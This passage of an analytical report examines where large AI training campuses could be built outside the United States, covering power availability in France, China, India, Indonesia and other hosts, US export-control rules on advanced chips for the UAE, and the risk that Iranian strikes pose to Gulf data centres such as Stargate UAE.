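| September 2026 | Start of phase-one work | Unclear |
| End of 2027 | 240 MW connection | Due |
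| Early 2028 | First three data centers | Due |
| End of 2029 | 700 MW connection | Due |
| No date | 1,400 MW connection | Design allows for it |

Work may not have started on time. The calendar lists the start of work as September 2026 in one place and 2027 in another, and archaeologists were due to dig on 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. Even if the first buildings open in early 2028, that will be more than two and a half years after the announcement, compared with 19 months for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The fast track shortens the wait for power, but the campus still had to go through a public consultation, a public inquiry and a change to the local zoning plan.

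The figures for the first phase are consistent. According to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, the regional environment authority expects the 11 planned buildings to use about 850 MW. At an average of 77 MW each, three buildings would need about 230 MW, just under the first grid stage. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 240 MW of facility power would leave 200 MW for computers, the maximum Mistral has reserved. Mistral could therefore fill the first phase and use it for a single training run on about 55,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

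Later phases may go to other tenants. According to Compare the Cloud, a Bpifrance representative told a parliamentary hearing in July that most of the demand for plots came from American companies. Critics in parliament question whether French nuclear power should serve foreign companies. Environmental groups have taken legal action over the site's 613 backup generators, its waste heat and leaks of persistent pollutants from its cooling systems.

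At the same peak PUE, the 700 MW due by the end of 2029 would support about 580 MW of IT load, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has. The campus should have little trouble getting chips, since Nvidia is one of its owners. Mistral raised $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for another site near Paris, according to W.Media's *SoftBank to invest €75 billion in AI Data Center buildouts across France*.

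### Larger French plans

In May 2026, SoftBank announced a bigger plan to build 5 GW in France for up to €75 billion, including 3.1 GW by 2031 at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain in the north (SoftBank Group, 2026). It plans 1 GW at Bosquel with the French company Sesterce, and the state utility EDF has chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for 400 MW at Bouchain. That leaves about 1.7 GW for Dunkirk.

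The first 3.1 GW has a budget of €45 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for buildings, land and utility works but less than half of its estimate with chips included, so tenants would probably have to supply much of the hardware. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* notes that SoftBank didn't explain how it would connect all this capacity. SoftBank obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in November 2026, according to Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). If the connection takes three years, the site could have power in late 2029, but the full amount would probably come in stages.

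Campus AI's owners also want to expand it to 3 GW across several French sites (Gulf Today, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France*, 2026). At a government investment summit in 2026, companies pledged about 10 GW in total (Chang, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, 2026). At full load, those 10 GW would use 88 TWh a year, nearly all of France's net electricity exports.

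An earlier pledge is a reason for caution about these figures. In February 2025 the cloud company Fluidstack signed a preliminary agreement with the government for a 1 GW campus in France. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reported that the first phase would open in 2026 and eventually hold 500,000 chips. There is no sign that this phase has opened.

### China's power and its shortage of chips

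China's generating capacity grew by about 430 GW in 2024 and 540 GW in 2025, reaching 3,890 GW, according to its National Energy Administration. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less on average than their rated capacity, so growth in consumption is a better guide to what the grid can supply. Consumption rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, about what eleven 5 GW campuses would use in a year. One such campus would use 0.4% of China's electricity, compared with a quarter of the UAE's.

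In 2022 China's government launched a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move data processing from the crowded coast to regions with cheap land and power. Five of its eight hubs are inland: Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing area. These remote hubs suit training better than inference. But local governments and companies built many data centers before they had customers, and Reuters reported in 2025 that some were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity.

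China can use its ample electricity to make up for less efficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system with 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, draws about 560 kW. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it does 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack but uses almost four times as much power, or 2.3 times as much for the same amount of computing. In late 2025 some western provinces reportedly offered to halve the electricity bills of data centers that used Chinese chips.

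Extra power can't make up for the chips Huawei is unable to make. A campus with 2.5 GW of IT load could run about 1.1 million GB200 GPUs. A Chinese campus would need about 3.6 million Ascend 910Cs and 5.3 GW to match it. That much power is under 0.5% of China's electricity consumption, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make only about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At that rate, making enough chips for one campus would take six years. Newer Ascend chips should reduce the number needed, but Chinese factories still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines and enough high-speed memory.

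Chinese developers also describe computing power as their main constraint. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less knowledge of the world than the leading proprietary models because it had used less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power.

Where Chinese developers train their models is stronger evidence of a chip shortage than what they say, since they might exaggerate a shortage to explain a weak result. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. They would have had little reason to go abroad if electricity had been the problem. If the United States allowed large sales of its best chips to China, Chinese companies could probably build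 multi-gigawatt campuses quickly.

### India and Indonesia

India's largest projects are in two coastal cities. One is Visakhapatnam, where Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years, including in a gigawatt-scale campus with the Adani group and the telecoms company Airtel. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, $15 billion would pay for more than a gigawatt of data center buildings without chips, but only about 400 MW with chips included. Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty, plans another gigawatt in the same city by 2030.

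Reliance, an Indian energy and telecoms group, is also building a campus at Jamnagar, which press reports put at up to 3 GW. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said in February 2026 that more than 120 MW would open in the second half of the year, but it is unclear whether that capacity has opened. India's data centers had a total capacity of about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025.

India's grid, with peak demand of around 250 GW, is large enough for such campuses. Its surplus comes mainly at midday, when solar farms in the northwest sometimes have to cut output because the power lines are full. India still depends heavily on coal in the evening, so a campus that needs firm power would have to use coal or pay for storage.

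Indonesia has a smaller project that is further along than many gigawatt plans. BDx has started building a 640 MW campus in West Java, according to Xinhua's *Singapore-based firm BDx breaks ground on 640 MW AI data center* (2026). The state utility has committed 845 megavolt-amperes of grid capacity, which is about 800 MW of usable power. The first of six buildings will have 120 MW of IT load, and its first contracted phase is due in early 2027. BDx expects to build the whole campus in about three years.

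### Paraguay, Ethiopia and Bhutan

Paraguay owns half of the 14 GW Itaipú dam and sells the power it doesn't need to Brazil. Its peak demand has grown to about 5 GW, and the surplus could be gone in the early 2030s. Bitcoin miners already use several hundred megawatts, including about 200 MW at one site in Yguazú, so a developer could reuse a miner's grid connection.

Ethiopia opened the 5,150 MW Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in September 2025. Engineers expect it to generate about 15.8 TWh a year, an average of only 1.8 GW. Ethiopia exports some electricity, and cryptocurrency miners have used around 600 MW, but about half the population has no electricity at home. In 2025 the state power company stopped accepting new miners.

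Bhutan has about 3.5 GW of hydropower. It sells much of the electricity to India and uses some to mine Bitcoin through a state-owned company. Most of its plants have little storage, so output falls sharply in the dry winter months, when the country imports power. An AI campus there would need an agreement with India to supply power during those months.

Bitcoin miners can use power that would not suit an AI campus, because they can switch off within minutes, need little internet bandwidth and often keep their machines in air-cooled containers. An AI campus needs firm power, liquid cooling, several fibre routes and technicians who can replace failed hardware quickly. All three countries are landlocked, so they depend on neighbours for access to undersea cables and for delivery of transformers that can weigh hundreds of tonnes.

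Cheap electricity is also worth less to an AI company than to a miner. Saving 3 cents per kilowatt-hour on a constant gigawatt would be worth about $260 million a year, less than 1% of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT load costs. A few months' delay in using the chips could easily cost more than the saving.

### What each host could offer by 2030

The figures below are estimates of facility power at one site at the end of 2030. The French estimate is the best supported because it is based on a signed grid contract.

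| Host | Power at one site | Access to advanced chips | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 GW or more, if the state gives one site priority | Restricted, with too few domestic chips | Inland hubs running, some largely idle |
| France | 0.5 to 1.2 GW | Good | Grid contract and phase-one permits at Fouju |
| India | 0.3 to 1 GW | Nvidia orders in place for smaller sites | Gigawatt projects at an early stage |
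| Indonesia | 0.3 to 0.8 GW | Unclear for this campus | First building under construction |
| Paraguay | 0.1 to 0.3 GW | Untested at this scale | Mostly Bitcoin mines |
| Ethiopia | 0.05 to 0.2 GW | Untested at this scale | Mostly Bitcoin mines |
| Bhutan | 0.05 to 0.1 GW | Untested at this scale | Mostly Bitcoin mines |

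## US permission to use the chips

Nobody may ship advanced American chips to Abu Dhabi without permission from the US Commerce Department, so a campus there could have land, power and finished buildings but no chips to put in them. G42 currently has permission to import as many as it can pay for, but that permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends it. G42 will probably not have finished any building beyond the first two by then. Buyers in Saudi Arabia still need export licences, while those in Norway, Canada and France in practice do not.

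### Why an American agency decides

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. American export law covers goods made in the United States and many foreign goods made with American technology, wherever they are. It also applies after delivery, so a company in Abu Dhabi may need permission again to resell its chips abroad or pass them to another firm in the same city. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

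Before shipping anything, an exporter has to check the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For chips, the product check depends largely on a performance score:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. US export rules multiply those two figures to score the chip, which gives about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, low enough to cover any chip that a developer would want for a large training run.

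The destination check uses Country Groups. Group A contains partners of the United States, and group B contains the many countries that can receive a range of goods under standard exceptions. Group D is for countries that raise a specific concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. A country can be in several groups, and the UAE was in B, D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule that changed its status. The chip controls apply to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the UAE needed chip licences because it was in D:4.

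When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS can refuse, approve a fixed quantity, or attach conditions such as security checks at the data center.

### From the 2023 controls to the first approvals

The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022. In November 2023 it began requiring licences for sales to the Gulf too, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries.

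The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule required licences worldwide and set different limits according to a country's perceived risk. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China could buy almost none. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in a middle tier, where the basic cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, although selected companies could apply for more. The cap would have allowed about 20,000 GB300s, which would use only 44 MW of IT load.

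The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have taken effect, according to Kharon, which analyses trade and sanctions risks. Two days after the announcement, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The partnership allows for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

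The agreement was political and left the 2023 controls in place, so each sale to the UAE still needed a licence. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reported that BIS approved some licences for Microsoft and Oracle projects there, but none for Emirati companies. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42 argued in October 2025 that it had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely.

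In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The table compares this amount with other quantities, again assuming 2.2 kW of IT load per GPU.

| Quantity | GPUs | IT load |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 77 MW |
| The same, if the limit counts two-GPU modules | 70,000 | 154 MW |
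| What G42 had sought per year | 100,000 | 220 MW |
| Maximum per year under the US-UAE partnership | 500,000 | 1,100 MW |

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100 MW data center. This agrees with the table because 77 MW of IT load would need about 96 MW of facility power at AWS's average efficiency in the UAE.

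The approval therefore covered enough chips for about two fifths to three quarters of the campus's first 200 MW, depending on how Commerce counts GPUs. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the whole 200 MW online. Some of those chips would have needed other licences, perhaps Oracle's. Just Security reported that by July G42 had received only the first batch.

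### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European countries. BIS enforces the chip licence requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the move alone would have ended the requirement for the UAE. BIS therefore added a rule that anyone shipping advanced chips to the UAE still needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

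The list covers Emirati government agencies, the Emirati company G42 and its cloud-computing subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI (now part of SpaceXAI).

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
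| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

"Other sensitive goods" refers to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers items from satellites to thermal cameras. BIS gave it to the American companies partly so they could equip their data centers with security cameras.

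The rule does not limit the number of chips. BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but those could cover a large number of chips, since the single approval for G42 in November covered 35,000.

G42, OpenAI and Oracle, the companies most likely to own or operate the chips at Stargate UAE, are all on the list. State-owned companies don't qualify as government agencies, so a company like TAQA or Mubadala would need its own approval. Anthropic isn't on the list either, so it would need a licence or BIS approval to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi. It might need approval even to rent Amazon's chips there, depending on whether BIS treats a cloud customer as an end user.

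A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which take part in ordinary licence reviews, have no stated role in this decision. A company on the list still needs a licence for certain prohibited uses and users, such as weapons programmes.

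### G42's deadline to become an American company

According to the rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The binding text is in Supplement No. 8, the approved list, where a note gives the same date, 270 days after the rule took effect, and makes the approval expire automatically unless BIS decides otherwise.

The rule doesn't define a US company, so the test could be where G42 is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. The note in the supplement doesn't provide for an extension if G42 changes owners, although the preamble implies one. If G42 misses the deadline, it can apply through the same 30-day process as any other company.

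Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling shares to Americans, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to TNW. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks and does not appear to have announced a deal by early December, four months before the deadline.

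G42's American shareholders already include Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on the board, and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Selling control would be a much bigger step for a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The buyer would depend on the Emirati state for customers, land and electricity, and the state would give up control of the company at the centre of its AI plans. A new American entity that owned only the chips might be easier to agree on, but it is unclear whether BIS would accept it.

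### Investment in the United States

The UAE also has to invest in American data centers. Under the May 2025 framework, it committed to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure and has since reaffirmed that promise, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Commerce gave no amount or timetable. Just Security reports that the department approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises.

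If matching means a dollar in America for each dollar in Abu Dhabi, the 1 GW of Stargate UAE would commit the UAE to another $30 to 38 billion in the United States. The full 5 GW would require $150 to 190 billion, or 11 to 14% of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in the American economy. The UAE could count the matching investment toward that pledge. Its trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July that the country was ahead of schedule on the pledge.

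At that rate the UAE would be financing about as much capacity in America as at home. American campuses might still fall behind the one in Abu Dhabi, because the largest American sites are short of power and grid connections more than money, and because the matching investment could go to many smaller sites. The matching investment makes the Abu Dhabi campus more expensive for the UAE, and it gives American companies and politicians a reason to want the chip sales to continue.

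### The administration's reasons

BIS justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's value as a military and commercial partner. The Federal Register notice cites the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, its decades of cooperation against Iran and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 strikes on Iran. It also describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also notes that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

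These are reasons to reward the UAE, but most have little to do with whether its data centers are safe places for the chips. The notice gives less evidence of that. It describes the UAE as a regional leader in export controls and mentions that BIS has an officer there who works with local authorities to prevent illegal resale. The State Department had been more cautious in April, when it offered continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

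The companies that benefit welcomed the decision. G42 called it an important milestone that reflected years of work with several US administrations. Talal Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, dismissed some of the criticism as inaccurate and argued that the change would make AI more secure (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Objections to the rule

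Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the United States gave up a great deal and got little in return. The November 2025 approvals came with security and reporting requirements, but these were attached to licences, so they don't automatically apply to chips that G42 buys without a licence. The authors fear that Chinese companies could use chips in the UAE remotely, and that the American government will have less power to protect model weights there. They found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They also expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and others to demand the same treatment.

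The argument about lost conditions is persuasive because the rule does not replace them. G42 has separately agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters, but a voluntary arrangement is easier to weaken than a licence condition. However, the description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" goes too far. G42 can buy any quantity for nine months, but BIS can then let the approval lapse. That deadline gives Washington considerable leverage if it is willing to use it.

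Another objection concerns the Trump family's financial ties to the UAE. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that Emirati officials and entities invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, backed the investment, which bought almost half of the company. The report counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE.

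MGX, the Emirati fund that receives favourable treatment under the July rule, used World Liberty Financial's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, rejected the suggestion that the investment had bought access to chips. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, he argued that the United States wanted to sell AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no one has found any of the parties guilty of improper conduct.

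The timing creates an obvious conflict of interest but doesn't show what caused the decision. The administration approved the same number of chips for Humain as for G42 in November, which suggests it had a general policy of selling to the Gulf. The UAE's support in the war could explain why it alone got better terms in July. Neither point explains why BIS singled out MGX, and BIS gave no reason in the notice. Whatever the cause, the dispute makes the rule more likely to become a target when power changes hands in Washington.

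### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are still in D:4, so chips for these countries need a licence. The July rule's approvals for American companies apply only in the UAE, so Amazon or SpaceXAI would also have to apply for a licence to install advanced chips in a Saudi data center.

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. It has approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of the 600,000 GPUs it hopes to deploy over three years. That may not cover even the 27,000 GPUs in its October 2026 plan, because about 21,000 are Vera Rubin chips, each of which does at least twice as much computing as a GB300. If Commerce counts equivalents by computing power, the Rubin chips alone would exceed the limit.

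Humain could still do as well as G42 on smaller projects. BIS licences usually last four years, which is plenty of time to build a 100 MW block and install the chips, and the licence would set the quantity and conditions in advance. For a 6 GW campus, though, Humain would need a long series of approvals, any of which could be late. The November approval came six months after Trump's visit to the region.

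*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that the two countries' partnerships with the United States also differ significantly in how much operational control American companies have and how clear the governance is.

### Norway, Canada and France

Norway, Canada and France are in A:5, along with the other Nordic countries and India. The Bureau of Industry and Security currently requires no chip licence for ordinary buyers there. But companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo need a licence wherever they operate, as the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. MGX's involvement in the French campus at Fouju therefore doesn't trigger a licence requirement.

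The legal basis for this freedom is weaker than it looks. BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule in a press release, but by mid-2026 it had not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

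In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) takes this to mean that the diffusion rule remains legally in effect, even though BIS doesn't enforce it.

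If a later administration started enforcing the rule, Norway, Canada and France would lose little, because all three were in its top tier. India and Iceland were in the middle tier and could face limits. A developer therefore runs much less risk of losing access to chips in Narvik or Fouju than in Abu Dhabi.

### A five-year project with a nine-month permission

G42 will need the chips only after years of work on land, power and buildings. In the central estimate, the UAE campus reaches 1.3 GW by the end of 2030, and only the first 200 MW is built before the April 2027 deadline. About 85% of the capacity would therefore need chips that G42 currently has no permission to import.

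Buying all the chips in advance makes little sense. The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE would take about 360,000 GB300s, and at Epoch AI's rate the servers and networks would cost about $21 billion. Many of the chips would sit in storage for a year or more while competitors installed newer, faster ones.

Oracle, OpenAI or Microsoft could own the chips instead of G42, and their approvals have no expiry date. G42 would then be a landlord that supplied buildings and power. TNW's claim that no operator can finance a campus of several gigawatts on access that it has to keep earning is therefore too strong. But G42's American tenants would have to raise the $21 billion, which G42 might otherwise have raised from Emirati state funds.

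The money most at risk is what G42 would spend before the chips arrive, about $9.6 billion on buildings, land and utility works for 800 MW. A lender would want to know that someone could fill the buildings, and a cautious builder might wait for an American tenant before starting each block. The deadline could slow construction even if BIS eventually extends the approval. Chips already in the UAE are probably safer, since the controls apply mainly to new shipments and transfers, although replacements for failed chips might need a licence.

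Congress may make an extension harder. In July 2026 legislators moved to attach three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. Under a March version of the act, on-site audits or electronic location checks could meet the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). G42 could comply with either, and a French or Norwegian campus would have to comply too.

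A tougher bill could follow. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported in November that many Republicans also want tighter controls, perhaps enough of them to override a veto. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, already refers to Warren as its chairman. She is one of the rule's strongest critics and could take over in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires.

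American companies on the approved list also face political risk. BIS issued the July rule without public comment and put it into effect the same day, and a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly. Washington introduced or changed the chip rules for the UAE four times from November 2023 to July 2026. A campus that takes five years to build will outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

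A complete cutoff still looks unlikely, because it would hurt Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI as well as an ally that the United States relied on in the war. BIS will more likely extend the approval, accept some form of American ownership or return G42 to ordinary licences. Delay is the more realistic danger. The central estimate assumes that the campus adds 22 MW a month. If those additions stopped for six months while the parties negotiated, the campus would have just under 1.2 GW at the end of 2030, about 130 MW less than the central estimate.

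## The Iran war and the plan to spread the UAE campus over several sites

The Abu Dhabi campus is within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Iran damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, named Stargate UAE as a target in April, and said it had hit two more Amazon buildings in Bahrain in July. It is not known to have hit the campus, but the UAE is reportedly considering other locations for everything after the first phase, which would leave at most 1 GW at the original site.

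### Damage to Amazon's data centers

The first strikes came within days of the start of the war. On 2 March, AWS announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Banking and payment services failed (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). AWS told customers to expect a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

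Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so customers can keep working in the other zones if a fire or flood closes one. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed in March because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

On 24 March AWS confirmed that drones had disrupted its Bahrain service again, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Around 1 April Iran hit another Amazon facility in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple a day earlier.

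The danger continued after a ceasefire in early April. In July the IRGC said it had fired missiles at two Amazon data centers in the Bahraini towns of Zallaq and Askar, and released satellite images of the damage. The IRGC has an interest in exaggerating, but OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that independent European satellite images support the claim.

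On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). The UAE site is one of three zones, and AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other damaged zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring service.

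Most AWS customers resumed work by restoring backups in other regions. The owner of a very large training run could also keep a backup of the model elsewhere, but would need another campus with hundreds of thousands of available chips to resume training.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

The IRGC also published a list of 18 technology companies it considered "legitimate targets". The list included G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, all partners in Stargate UAE, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

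On 3 April an IRGC officer, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the campus by name in a video. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes a threat of "complete and utter annihilation" and describes satellite and night-vision footage of the site. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Zolfaghari as saying that Iran would retaliate if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. The safety of the campus therefore depends partly on American military decisions that G42 and the UAE don't control.

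Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) takes the warning seriously because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centers. The campus is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. A missile aimed at the base could hit the campus by mistake, but the air defences around the base may also protect the campus.

The project has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Al Eqtisadiah. The threat may not be the reason, since OpenAI has also dropped the name from its newer projects elsewhere.

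### Why a large campus is hard to defend

A campus covering 19 to 26 square kilometres can't be moved or hidden. Anyone can buy satellite images of it, so Iran can choose targets there months in advance.

An attacker can also shut down a data center by damaging its cooling or power equipment, without hitting the chips. A 100 MW building gives off about 100 MW of heat, and if the cooling stops, the operator has to shut down the computers within minutes. Much of the cooling equipment has to be outdoors or on the roof to release that heat. The substations' large transformers are also outdoors, and a replacement can take years to arrive unless the grid company has a spare. The Bahrain data center went offline in March even though the drone only landed nearby.

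All the buildings on a campus may depend on the same few power lines, substations and gas pipelines. Backup generators can cover a short outage, but supplying a gigawatt for weeks would take enormous amounts of fuel. Losing the fibre cables would disrupt training less than losing power would, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the campus, but it would immediately interrupt inference for outside users.

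Defence is also expensive compared with attack, since an attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars and a missile to shoot it down can cost millions. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, each of the two finished 100 MW buildings would be worth about $3.8 billion once filled with chips. Air defences would have to be nearly perfect. If Iran launched 50 drones and the defenders stopped 96% of them, two would still get through.

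### The reported redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the attacks started, according to the Reuters investigation that The Straits Times published on 11 September. Its six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions. All six said the plan was being revised, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE.

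The sources described several protective measures:

- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling systems
- some underground data centers, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, possibly inside mountains

Backup power and cooling would address the weaknesses that the March strikes exposed. Building underground would protect the chips, which make up most of a data center's value, but a large site would still need substations and cooling equipment on the surface. Underground construction therefore makes more sense for a small military facility than for a gigawatt training campus.

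The mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast of the UAE. They are less than 200 km from Iran, while the Al Dhafra site is about 250 km away. Data centers in the mountains would have stronger natural protection but less warning of an attack.

An industry executive and another person expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection and the rest to be built elsewhere. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, because G42 could finish the first phase on schedule and still change everything after it.

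Some coverage makes the redesign sound more settled than it is. Stan (2026) uses the headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, but notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved a new masterplan. The UAE does not appear to have published one by early December. Nagraj reported that the first two buildings were complete, which fits the expectation that the first phase would continue.

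### What spreading the sites would achieve

If G42 built the remaining 4 GW as eight sites of 500 MW, a strike that disabled one would remove a tenth of the project's capacity. Each site would also be a less attractive target. But all eight would need their own substations, backup systems and security staff, and the UAE would have to stretch its air defences over more places.

Every part of the UAE is within about 450 km of Iran, so spreading the campus over several sites would still leave them all in range. Iran could also attack several sites on the same day, as it did to Amazon's.

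The redesign would limit the size of training runs at the original site. Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1 GW of Stargate UAE. If G42 builds all of that near Al Dhafra and puts the rest elsewhere, the original site would have at most 40% of the IT load likely at the largest American campus by the end of 2030. If the sources meant only the first 200 MW, the site will not grow any further. A training run too large for the site would have to use several sites at once, which is possible in principle but harder.

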